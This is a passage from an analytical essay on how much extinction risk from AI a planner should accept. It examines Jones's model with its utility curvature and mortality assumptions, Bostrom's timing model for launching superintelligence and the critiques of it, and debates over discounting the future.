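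Bounded utility explains the low cutoffs in the other two rows. When γ is 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. If utility without AI stayed at 6, unlimited wealth would justify a risk of up to 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. But people would also get richer without AI. Growth of 2% a year raises their average utility to 6.5 when the planner discounts later years at an effective 2% a year, as in this version of the model. Ordinary growth therefore provides half of the possible gain from 6 to 7. AI can add only the other half, so the cutoff falls to 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1%.

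With 10% growth the average is 6.83, already close to the ceiling of 7, so going from very fast growth to infinite wealth adds little. Jones says in SIEPR's article that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity". This holds only if the ceiling is near. With γ = 1.01 the ceiling is 106, far above what 10% growth reaches soon, and infinite consumption raises the cutoff from 35% to 93%.

### One number for several attitudes

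Economists use γ to describe how much less a dollar helps a rich person than a poor one, how much a person dislikes gambling with income, and how reluctant people are to consume less now in order to consume more later. People may feel differently about each of these, but a planner with the standard utility function has a single γ for all of them.

Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, tested whether one number is enough to describe utility curvature, using a 2005 telephone survey of 278 Americans, 207 of whom answered the same questions again six months later. To measure attitudes to inequality, interviewers asked which would make a bigger difference, $1,000 to a family with the respondent's income or $4,000 to a similar family with twice that income. Someone who finds the two equal has a γ of 2, because doubling a family's income quadruples the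 money needed for the same benefit. For risk, respondents chose between a job with a guaranteed income and one that could pay either more or less. Other questions covered making a purchase now or in a year, and giving money to adult children.

The answers implied very different values of γ. Average γ was 2.3 to 3.0 for inequality and 6.6 for large gambles over income. Median γ was 0.6 for shifting spending over time and 13.2 for gifts to children. People who disliked inequality also tended to dislike risk, but the correlation was only about 0.3. Kimball and colleagues conclude that no single γ can describe all these attitudes, although they warn that the questions were hard and the sample small.

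Depending on which of these numbers is used, the same survey could support near-total caution about AI or none. In Jones's second model, the answers about inequality give a cutoff of about 2% to 4% with 10% growth. The answers about timing give a cutoff of 100%, because with γ at 0.6 utility grows fast enough to make the discounted value of success infinite.

The inequality questions come closest to measuring what Jones's planner needs to know, which is how much further wealth benefits people who already have a lot. Dislike of gambling is separate from this. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue that people are cautious about risk partly because extra money is worth less to them the more they have, and partly because of an independent attitude to "pure risk". Someone could believe that wealth keeps improving lives at almost any level and still refuse a one-in-three chance of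 extinction because they think nobody should take gambles of that size. A high γ would produce the same refusal, but it would misrepresent how much that person thinks extra wealth is worth.

Market data don't settle the number either. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that separated attitudes to risk from attitudes to the timing of consumption. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger estimates, they found an average of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. They also found that modellers systematically choose higher values than researchers estimate. An economist who accepted the lower figure would use a utility function close to logarithmic, and so get results close to Jones's most permissive ones.

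In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) argues for a higher γ, partly because measured values are around 1.5. Another reason comes from investing, where logarithmic utility leads to the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets to maximise long-run growth. Following it strictly produces very risky portfolios, perhaps because small errors in the estimated probabilities make the bets much too large. That is a good reason for caution when the probabilities are doubtful, as they are with AI, but it doesn't show that the hundredth million dollars is worthless to its owner.

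### Where to put zero

Jones sets the utility of death at zero, which is harmless on its own, as the toy case showed. But the modeller must then decide how far above zero to place an ordinary year of life, and that is a claim about how much people value living. Jones makes this choice by setting v = 6.

*The Economics of p(doom)* uses the same family of curves but sets utility to zero when consumption equals one unit, which represents bare subsistence. With a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year after success, the cutoff is 45% for γ = 1 but 0.28% for γ = 1.5. Those figures imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 units. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million for the average American, compared with Jones's $250,000.

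Hardly anyone values a year of their own life at hundreds of years of consumption. If we keep every other assumption and reset the curve so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the 0.28% cutoff rises to about 16%, and the cutoff for γ = 1 rises from 45% to 59%. Curvature still matters, but most of the gap between 0.28% and 16% comes from the choice of unit. That gap is an artifact of convention unless someone believes the higher valuation of life. A person might defend that valuation by arguing that extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves, but they should make that argument openly, and nothing about subsistence supports it.

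Jones's own calibration also gives implausible results at incomes far from today's. With γ = 2, the utility of a year falls below zero for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, so the calibration implies that their lives are worse than death. For an American of 1870, with an eighteenth of today's income, it gives a utility of −11. Logarithmic utility gives 3.1, about half of today's figure, which is at least believable. Jones mentions a related problem raised by the economist Sherwin Rosen. A year of life can't sensibly be worth less than a year's consumption, since someone who dies loses the consumption too.

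If AI makes people richer, the utility curve needs to be right only for incomes above today's, but the historical evidence covers only incomes up to today's.

### From a pay rise to a 55-fold gain

People reveal something about γ, the curvature of utility, when they choose jobs, buy insurance or decide how much to save. Those choices usually involve income changes of a few per cent, or occasionally a doubling, but Jones's planner uses the resulting γ to value a 55-fold gain. Utility curves for different values of γ that barely differ over the smaller changes differ greatly over a gain that large.

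| Consumption | Utility of a year, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10% higher | 6.10 | 6.09 | 6.09 |
| Twice as high | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 55 times as high | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Infinite | No limit | 7 | 6.5 |

The choice of a standard curve can matter even if everyone agrees about γ at today's income. Averaging the first two curves in the table gives a curve with a curvature of 1.5 today and a value of 6 for a year of life, the same as the standard curve with γ = 1.5. An economist who could observe only small changes in income would struggle to tell the two apart. But the standard curve has a ceiling of 8, while the averaged curve has none because half of it is logarithmic. In Jones's second model with 10% growth, the cutoff is about 10% with the standard curve and about 24% with the averaged one. With infinite consumption, the cutoffs are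 17% and 100%.

There is also direct evidence that γ changes with the size of the stakes. Kimball and colleagues asked people about gambles of two sizes. Average γ was 6.6 when the lucky outcome doubled income and 24.4 when it raised income by only 20%. Under the standard utility function, each person's γ would be the same for both gambles. If measured curvature keeps falling as the stakes grow, Jones's cautious results exaggerate how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. But that would be another extrapolation, and people's dislike of small losses may explain much of the difference.

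*The Economics of p(doom)* similarly warns that it is "uncharted territory" to take a γ that describes how individuals spread their spending over time and use it to decide how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

### Losing a tenth of humanity or risking all of it

Jones's planner treats a certain loss of a tenth of the population the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone. A summary of his 2023 lecture for Princeton's online Markus' Academy connects this to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare. For a total utilitarian planner, each death subtracts the same amount from that sum whether or not everyone else dies too.

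There is a case for valuing each life equally, regardless of how many people die together. A road-safety agency that gave more weight to deaths that happen together would spend more to prevent one crash that kills a hundred people than to prevent a hundred crashes that kill one person each. Many people would find that hard to justify to the families of those killed in the smaller crashes. But extinction differs from both cases because no one would be left alive.

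Treating extinction as worse than the individual deaths it includes can change the answer more than γ does. Suppose it is k times as bad. In the simple model, the planner then stops when v reaches g/(kδ), so doubling k has the same effect on that rule as doubling the annual risk. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, g/(kδ) falls below 6 once k exceeds 1.67, which means counting extinction as about two-thirds worse than the deaths of eight billion separate people. The planner who would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction under logarithmic utility would then never turn AI on.

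*The Economics of p(doom)* offers an evolutionary explanation for why k might be more than 1. When some members of a population die, the survivors can have children and restore its numbers, but extinction leaves no survivors. Natural selection may therefore have made people more averse to a risk that everyone shares than to an equal risk that each person faces separately. This would explain the intuition that k is more than 1 without showing that it is right. Longtermists usually justify it on the grounds that extinction also prevents future lives, which makes k depend on whether people who never exist count as a loss.

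Another approach is to apply diminishing returns to the number of people. If the value of a population grows with its square root, losing a tenth of humanity for certain destroys about 5% of the value, while a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone destroys 10% on average. harsimony tried versions of this in Jones's second model, in a scenario where AI brings infinite consumption and raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. When every extra person counted equally, the planner accepted a 52% risk of extinction. Logarithmic returns to population lowered that to 36%, and a more sharply curved function lowered it to 8%. These figures depend heavily on the starting population, which harsimony sets to 1 in some versions for convenience, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

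### Why philosophers seldom discuss curvature

Philosophers who write about existential risk rarely mention γ, mainly because their comparisons don't require it. They usually count lives or units of welfare. If preventing extinction allows a trillion more people to live about as well as people do now, the comparison doesn't depend on how good it would be to be 55 times richer. Greaves and MacAskill compare different ways of spending money to do good, so the planner gives up money to gain lives. Bostrom's 97% comes from years of life expectancy, so it doesn't require a utility function for consumption either.

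Economists and philosophers also start from different quantities. Economists observe what people consume and need a curve to convert it into welfare. Philosophers can start with welfare itself, which already accounts for the diminishing returns to consumption. A life with twice the welfare of another might have required twice the income or a hundred times as much. Applying a second curve to welfare would require a separate ethical claim, such as that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off.

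The value of extra consumption still matters when γ is left out, because the very low longtermist cutoffs depend on success with AI adding little to the value of the future. This assumption is plausible if the welfare of each life has a ceiling not far above today's level. Without a ceiling, a future in which everyone is thousands of times richer could be several times better than an equally populous future without AI, and a planner might accept a considerable risk for it. The ceiling in Jones's model applies to each person separately, so if AI allowed more people to exist, total welfare could keep growing even after everyone had reached it.

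### How much better is a very rich life?

Disagreement over γ would be easier to resolve if economists asked each other how much better one life is than another, instead of debating the parameter itself. Some people already spend about $2.2 million a year, which is fifty-five times average American consumption. Economists could ask how much better a year of such a life is than a year of an ordinary American's, measured against not living that year at all. Logarithmic utility implies that it is two-thirds better, while γ = 2 implies about one-sixth and γ = 3 about one-twelfth.

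Two economists who use different values of γ might both answer this question with "about 40% better". If so, they disagreed about the risk cutoff only because they followed different conventions. The averaged curve described earlier gives about 42%, and if they both adopted it, both would get a cutoff of about 24% under Jones's other assumptions.

If one of them answers "two-thirds" and the other "one-sixth", their disagreement is substantive. Studying people who are already rich could narrow the gap a little, but they can afford cooks, drivers and doctors because most other people are poorer. If everyone had $2.2 million a year to spend, that help would be expensive for everyone unless machines provided it. But everyone could also buy things that even the richest people can't buy today. Whether such goods would make life only slightly better, as a nearby ceiling requires, depends on what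 they turn out to be.

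## Longer lives as a benefit of AI

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because extra consumption can't make a year of life much better than it already is. But AI might also help people live longer. An AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% could plausibly help cure cancer and heart disease, and an extra year of life is worth about as much as any other year, however rich people have become.

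### Halving the death rate

In Jones's second model, 1% of people die each year without AI, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. He assumes that successful AI halves that rate, which extends life expectancy to 200 years and raises the risk cutoffs steeply.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
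| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Most of the increase comes from how the planner adds up welfare over all future years. Each year counts 2% less than the one before, with 1% due to discounting, after allowing for births, and 1% due to deaths. At that rate, constant yearly welfare adds up to 50 years' worth. Halving deaths lowers the rate to 1.5% and raises the total to about 67 years' worth. This gives a cutoff of 1 − 50/67, or 25%, even if AI makes nobody richer.

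Curvature therefore matters much less when AI also reduces deaths. Raising γ from 1.01 to 3 lowers the cutoff by a factor of 18 if AI only raises growth, but by a factor of only about 2 if AI also halves deaths.

Jones explains this by saying that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". Suppose AI brought a 0.3% annual risk of extinction but cut the annual risk of dying from other causes from 1% to 0.5%. Each person's annual chance of dying would fall from 1% to 0.8%, so his planner would want AI whatever the value of γ. This assumes that extinction is no worse than the individual deaths it involves. Someone who thinks it is more than two-thirds worse than those deaths would reject AI in this example.

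### When the future is hardly discounted

Putting more weight on the future pushes the cutoff towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives but raises it if AI does, which Jones calls a surprise. He lowers the discount rate so that discounted welfare shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. The future is then worth about 182 years of steady welfare without AI and 2,000 with it. Even with γ at 3, the cutoff in the infinite-consumption case is 91%, compared with 0.9% if AI leaves mortality unchanged.

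These figures depend heavily on people who do not yet exist. The model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean that the population grows faster forever. If the planner counted only people alive today and didn't discount their later years, halving mortality would double their remaining years from 100 to 200. The cutoff with γ = 2 and infinite consumption would then be about 52%. The extra descendants account for the rise from 52% to 91%.

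The exact cutoff also depends on how far Jones lowered the discount rate. He chose −0.45%, net of the birth rate, to keep the sums finite. At −0.49% the cutoff would be 98%, and at −0.5% welfare with AI would be infinite.

He offers a simpler case to show that the population growth is not essential. Suppose that N people are born every year, each lives for L years, and each year of life has utility u. At any time N × L people are alive, and if AI carries an extinction risk of δ, expected welfare per year is

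(1 − δ) × N × L × u.

Doubling lifespans doubles total welfare, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50%. This shows that a large risk can be worth taking without endless population growth, though the cutoff is much lower than 91%. The result still depends on a larger population, because if people live twice as long and the number of births stays the same, twice as many people are alive at once.

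If land, energy or policy limited the number of people alive, longer lives would mean fewer births. The total number of years lived would stay the same, and the cutoff for a planner who hardly discounts the future would fall back towards zero. A longtermist using this model could therefore accept almost no risk or more than 90%, depending on how births respond to longer lives. How births would respond in a distant society is a factual question, but each version of the model includes an assumed answer.

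### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom needs no assumption about births, because he counts only the interests of people who already exist. His figure of 40 remaining years is roughly global life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. He gets 1,400 years by assuming that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. These figures give his cutoff of 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the cutoff is 33% (1 − 40/60). If life afterwards is also twice as good, the cutoff rises from 97% to 98.6% in the first case and from 33% to 67% in the second.

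He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing surgery is not safe either, because the disease will eventually kill the patient. He considers this a better comparison than Russian roulette, where declining to play carries no risk.

The 97% depends on valuing very distant years as much as near ones. With a discount of 3% a year, 40 expected years count as about 18 and 1,400 as about 33, so the same formula gives a cutoff of 44%. Bostrom wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

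### How long to wait

Most of the paper is about when to launch superintelligence. In the basic timing model, people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year until launch, while safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining AI risk each year. Suppose the risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of it annually. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and they would have had an even chance of a very long life, so the wait costs 1.25 points. Waiting is worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year of research removes less of it, until the gain no longer covers the deaths. Bostrom's formula puts that point at

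risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. With a tenth removed each year, people should launch when the risk reaches about 19%. The starting risk isn't in the formula, so a more dangerous start means a longer wait but not a safer launch.

| Starting risk | 1% of the risk removed each year | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
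|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
| Risk at launch, after any wait | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years instead of 31.4, an error that a forum reader found by recalculating the figure. Long waits are unnecessary if research is very fast, and if it is very slow, they are worthwhile only when the starting risk is extreme.

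He then adds a 3% discount, a doubling in the quality of life and a declining value of extra years, one after another. With a 50% starting risk and a tenth removed each year, the best wait changes from 9.4 years to 11.3, then 6.7, then 8.4. If research removes only 1% a year, the best wait varies far more, from none to 29 years, back to none, and then to 4.4 years. Discounting alone favours delay, because it shrinks the value of distant centuries. But if life after launch would be much better, discounting can favour haste, because an impatient person wants to reach that life sooner.

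This model probably understates how quickly the value of extra years declines. Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, based on research in health economics. Without discounting, someone with that curvature and 40 years left would accept a coin toss between immediate death and 102 more years. He says that few people would accept such a toss to double their remaining life, and it is hard to believe that many would do it for two and a half times as much. As with consumption, a curve that fits choices about ordinary lifespans may be a poor guide to lifespans of centuries.

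People also have different interests in the launch date. If a tenth of the risk disappears each year, the formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should launch at a risk of 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is 13%. Bostrom adds that giving priority to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Old people may want to delay for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, but he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

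### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. In his example, research removes 70% of the risk a year for about the first four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. At these rates, if AGI were available today with a 20% risk, the best pause before deployment would be 1.3 years. It would be under four months at a 5% risk and about six years at 99%.

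If the planner can also control how soon AGI arrives, the best plan in the model is often to get there faster and then pause before launch, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is due in ten years, the risk is 50% and research removes 5% of it each year until then. The best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch, almost nine years ahead of schedule.

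The advice to hurry depends on those assumed rates of safety progress. In the model, developers can skip ten years of preparation and still make all the rapid safety progress that comes when AGI arrives. If a hurried laboratory were less able to study its system, or if competitors kept it from pausing, it could miss out on the earlier safety work without making that rapid progress later.

Bostrom also models safety tests, which let the launch date depend on the evidence. In two scenarios, testing raises expected welfare, though it delays launch in only one. In the first, the average wait grows from 3.9 to 5.1 years and the average risk at launch falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. In the second, the wait shrinks from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers can launch early when a system keeps passing.

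### Now, later or never

The 97% cutoff comes from comparing launching now with never launching, which makes launching now look better than it is. The basic timing model, which starts with a 50% risk and removes a tenth of it each year, gives these results for people alive today.

| Decision | Extinction risk at launch | Share of today's people alive just before launch | Average remaining years of life |
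|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | None from AI | Not applicable | 40 |
| Launch now | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| Wait 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 |
| Wait 30 years | 2% | 47% | 668 |

If launching AI now carries a 50% risk of extinction, it gives people 660 more years of life on average than never launching, but 210 fewer than waiting 9.4 years. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions should therefore reject an immediate launch, even though the risk is far below the cutoff above which never launching would be better. Waiting 30 years gives existing people only about 5% fewer expected years than launching now, and it cuts the risk of extinction to 2%.

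He warns that a real pause may not work like this. It could drive research into secret or military programmes, let computing power build up until progress resumes explosively, or become a permanent ban. He thinks the least troublesome pause is one where a leading developer uses its lead to work on safety, because it ends when a rival catches up. But current leads last only a few months. A forum critic replied that many of his examples are failed pauses, which don't count against a pause that works. That is true, but governments can only choose to attempt a pause, so the chance of failure still matters.

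### Longer lives without superintelligence

Several commenters objected that superintelligence and death within decades are not the only options. Medicine might extend lives greatly without superintelligence, perhaps with help from narrower AI. That possibility raises the value of never launching in the cutoff formula. If people now alive had a 10% chance of reaching a 1,400-year life expectancy through ordinary medicine, their average life expectancy without superintelligence would be 176 years, and the cutoff would fall from 97% to 87%. With a 50% chance, the cutoff would be about 49%.

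Bostrom agrees that this could greatly change the best launch date. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90%, since most of them would live to see the launch. He also models mortality falling to the 1,400-year level as soon as AGI becomes available. With AGI available today and a 50% risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate, and to 15 years at 1.5%.

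One commenter objected that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that longevity research has progressed slowly, and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, even though it might already work. He said he would welcome progress in either because it could make a longer wait worthwhile. He gave reasons for pessimism but no probability, although the calculation above shows that the probability matters a great deal.

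For his average, he also assumes that everyone gets the treatments. If only a tenth of people received the 1,400-year life expectancy and everyone else kept their 40 years, the cutoff would be about 77%.

### The wish that humanity continue

Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. His 2026 calculation gives no weight to whether humanity survives after everyone now living has died. Critics replied that people alive today care whether humanity outlives them, so even an analysis restricted to their interests should include it.

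The forum reader who had corrected the timing table calculated how much concern for future generations would change the best launch date. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its remaining level each year, the best date for existing people is eight months away and gives them 1,120 years of life on average. If they would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect 1,008. The extinction risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. In every case in the basic table, giving up a tenth of the expected years delayed launch by at least four years.

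Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. A commenter who shared his doubts pointed to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked plainly, did not find extinction uniquely bad. The survey is good evidence that few people are longtermists, but the forum reader's test requires only modest concern for the future. People can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care about extinction.

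The forum reader who ran that test also imagined killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, slightly more than 40, so the killing is acceptable under the simple formula. The result is the same for a 97% chance of killing everyone, although the massacre would leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that the formula was meant to show only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that there may be other moral reasons against killing people by lottery.

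### Who should decide

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper contains nothing about consent. Unlike a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery, a laboratory that launches superintelligence chooses for everybody. Requiring unanimous agreement would amount to a ban, so he proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom's calculation doesn't show what people would choose either.

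Replying to a similar complaint on the forum, Bostrom said that one can analyse a patient's options without taking the decision away from the patient. The analysis could inform voters as well as a planner. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it leaves open whether anyone may act on the result without asking the people affected. Someone can believe that an operation would help a patient and still think it wrong to perform it against the patient's will.

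Haggstrom also complains that the paper makes it easy for Bostrom to disown any reckless policy as merely the result of the standpoint he chose to examine. Bostrom does say of that standpoint, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance", and he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethical view. He states the restriction to this standpoint in the paper's subtitle and again near the start. But some of the paper's conclusions, such as the claim that surgery is the appropriate analogy, appear without that condition, and a hurried policymaker could easily miss it.

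### Exchanging the assumptions

Jones, an economist, gets cutoffs above 90% by giving future people almost full weight, and Bostrom, a longtermist philosopher, gets 97% by giving them none. These results don't fit the idea that economists accept high risks while longtermist philosophers put future generations first. Bostrom was also a philosopher in 2003, when he defended long delays, so his profession doesn't explain why his two positions differ.

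Jones and Bostrom's different assumptions explain their disagreement better than their professions do. With 10% growth, γ = 2 and halved mortality, Jones's cutoff is 29%. Using Bostrom's lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years in the same model raises the cutoff to about 72%. Also counting only existing people and not discounting their later years raises it to 97%. The model then gives Bostrom's answer, even with an economist's utility curve and a low ceiling on the value of wealth.

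## Discounting the future

Jones and Bostrom both had to decide how much weight to give a year of welfare that comes later. Governments face the same question when they consider a flood barrier that will protect people a century from now. They usually answer it with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses weight for each year of delay. At 4% a year, $1,000 of benefits in 100 years counts as about $20 today.

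### The Ramsey rule

Economists often build the discount rate from a formula that they call the Ramsey rule:

discount rate for consumption = ρ + γg.

The discount rate is ρ + γg, where ρ is pure time preference, γ is utility curvature and g is growth in consumption, as in the formula for interest rates. If consumption grows by 2% a year and γ is 2, an extra dollar does about 4% less good each year, because the people who get it are richer. Adding a ρ of 1% gives a discount rate of 5%.

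The rule applies to small amounts of consumption, not to welfare itself, a distinction Ramsey insisted on. Someone who can lend at 5% should be equally pleased with £100 now and £105 in a year, but may still care just as much about next year's enjoyment as about this year's.

People give future benefits less weight for three reasons: the recipients may be richer, they may never exist, and the benefits come later. Hardly anyone objects in principle to the first two, though estimates of how rich future people will be and how likely they are to exist differ. The moral dispute is about whether welfare matters less merely because it comes later.

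### Why growth doesn't make extinction matter less

Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year for a century, making people about seven times as rich. With γ = 2, an extra dollar then does only about a fiftieth of the good it does today. That is a strong reason not to give up much now to make those people slightly richer. But extinction would take their whole lives. On the scale from Jones's model, a year of an average American's life has a utility of 6 today, and a year of life in that richer world has a utility of about 6.9, so losing the later year would be worse.

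The Ramsey rule gives the same answer if the calculation accounts for richer people being willing to pay more to stay alive. In a century, a year of life would be worth about 360 times today's annual consumption, compared with 6 times today. Discounting at about 4% a year for a century divides 360 by 52, which again gives 6.9. An analyst who applied the 4% rate but left the value of a year of life at 6 would get about 0.11, which is 60 times too low.

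### The chance that nobody will be there

The economist Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government, discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year to allow for the chance of human extinction. This is just an expected utility calculation, which weights future welfare by the chance that humanity survives to experience it. At Stern's rate, that chance is about 90% after a century and 37% after a thousand years.

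In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek restrict the discount rate to background risk, meaning risk that doesn't depend on the decision at hand. In Jones's model, the planner is deciding whether to accept the risk from AI, so that risk already appears as δ, the probability of extinction. If the planner also put it into the discount rate, a more dangerous AI would make the future seem less worth protecting.

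Official formulas sometimes combine these reasons for discounting. HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis*, for example, uses ρ for a broader rate that includes pure time preference as just one component. Two people can therefore agree on a ρ of 1% even though one means impatience and the other means the chance of a disaster.

### The case against pure time preference

The philosopher Derek Parfit defended Ramsey's rejection of discounting, first alone, as in "An Attack on the Social Discount Rate" (1981), and then with the economist Tyler Cowen in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992). They argue that when a harm occurs matters no more morally than where it occurs. Nobody thinks an injury matters less for each mile between us and the victim. If distance makes it harder to help, or less certain that help will arrive, they say we should account for that difficulty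 or uncertainty directly.

Greaves and colleagues ask whether we should save one person from torture ten years from now or two people a hundred years from now, if nothing else depends on the choice. It seems clear to them that we should save the two. Anyone whose pure time preference is above about 0.8% a year would have to save the one.

Compounding makes even small discount rates matter a great deal over long periods. At 1% a year, the deaths of eight billion people 2,300 years from now would count for less than one death today. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in a lecture that rules for nuclear waste, which require a very low chance of leaks over ten thousand years, make sense only if there is virtually no discounting.

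Some of the people who lose from discounting are already alive. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) explains that generations overlap, so a planner with pure time preference gives less weight to a younger person's whole life than to an older person's. At 3% a year, someone born 25 years after you would count for about half as much as you do. Few people who accept a 3% rate for projects lasting centuries would weigh their own children's lives that way.

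Economists have often shared these doubts. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* finds that scepticism about time preference has traditionally dominated economic thought and that economists have only recently given it much importance.

### People's own preferences

Defenders of discounting can reply that people care less about later welfare, including their own, and that a government should respect what its citizens want. This argument makes some sense for choices that affect only the people making them. If a woman would rather have a good holiday at 30 than a slightly better one at 60, a planner has little reason to overrule her.

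But even one person's preferences don't clearly support the discount rate she uses today. At 60 she may wish she had saved more, and a planner who cares about her whole life should count that later preference too. Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, conclude that a benevolent planner will generally give future consumption more weight than the typical person does. Preferences are an even weaker argument for discounting when other people are harmed. My great-grandchildren can't vote on today's policies, and my impatience about my own holiday is no reason to count their pain for less.

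### Market returns: Stern and Nordhaus

Another defence of discounting is that money can be invested to earn a return. At 5% a year, $100 invested today becomes about $13,000 after 100 years. Spending the $100 on a project that gives people $1,000 a century from now would leave them much worse off than investing it for them. Discounting at the market return rules out such projects.

This was the main issue between Stern and William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the best-known models of climate policy. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, describe the two dominant approaches as based on market prices and on ethics. Stern began with ethics. He saw no reason to favour earlier generations, so he allowed only the 0.1% for extinction. Adding 1.3% for growth, with logarithmic utility, gave him a rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus began with observed returns and chose ρ and γ to fit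 them, which gave a long-term rate of about 4.5%. Climate damage of $1,000 in a hundred years counts for about $250 today at Stern's rate and $12 at Nordhaus's. Stern therefore called for much stronger action, even though both men expected climate change to do serious harm.

A rate chosen to fit the market can still have awkward ethical consequences. Nordhaus described γ as an aversion to inequality between generations and considered a value of 3 in one example. Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor replied that, with γ = 3, a dollar does 125 times as much good for someone with a fifth of a rich person's resources as for the rich person, so it would be worth transferring money between them even if 99% of it were lost on the way. They asked whether Nordhaus favoured such transfers today. Someone who doesn't should hesitate to use the same γ to argue that we should do little for later generations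 because they will be rich.

The argument from market returns is sound for choosing between two methods of making future people richer, but it doesn't show how much their welfare matters. It also assumes that they will exist to receive the money, and no investment can compensate people for an extinction that prevents them from ever being born.

The disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus is a poor guide to disagreement about AI because the growth part of their discount rates doesn't apply to extinction. Without it, Stern's rate is 0.1% and Nordhaus's is 1.5%, which are their rates of pure time preference. Constant welfare that lasts forever is worth 1/rate years of present welfare, so it is worth 1,000 years at Stern's rate and 67 at Nordhaus's. Nordhaus's full rate of 4.5% would reduce this to 22 years, but only by including the growth part.

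### Special duties to people near us

Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers' children without thinking that their own are worth more. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that philosophers have been quick to agree on a zero rate of pure time preference because they neglected such reasons for partiality. A whole generation might have similar reasons to favor its children's generation over later ones, which are more and more distantly related to it.

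Mogensen responds to two objections from Parfit. One is that special ties give no reason to discount grave harms. A parent may buy a present for their own daughter instead of for a stranger, but that doesn't entitle them to poison the stranger's water. Launching a dangerous technology imposes a risk on people, so it seems closer to poisoning the stranger's water than to not buying the stranger a present.

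Kinship also does not justify a discount rate that compounds forever. We are closer to our grandchildren than to people living in a thousand years, but hardly closer to those people than to others living a thousand years after them. One philosopher in a survey by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues therefore favoured a positive rate that falls to zero within a few generations. If the weight we give people fell to a tenth of its present level and stayed there, a million years at today's level of welfare would still be worth about 100,000 years of the present, compared with 100 years at a constant discount rate of 1%.

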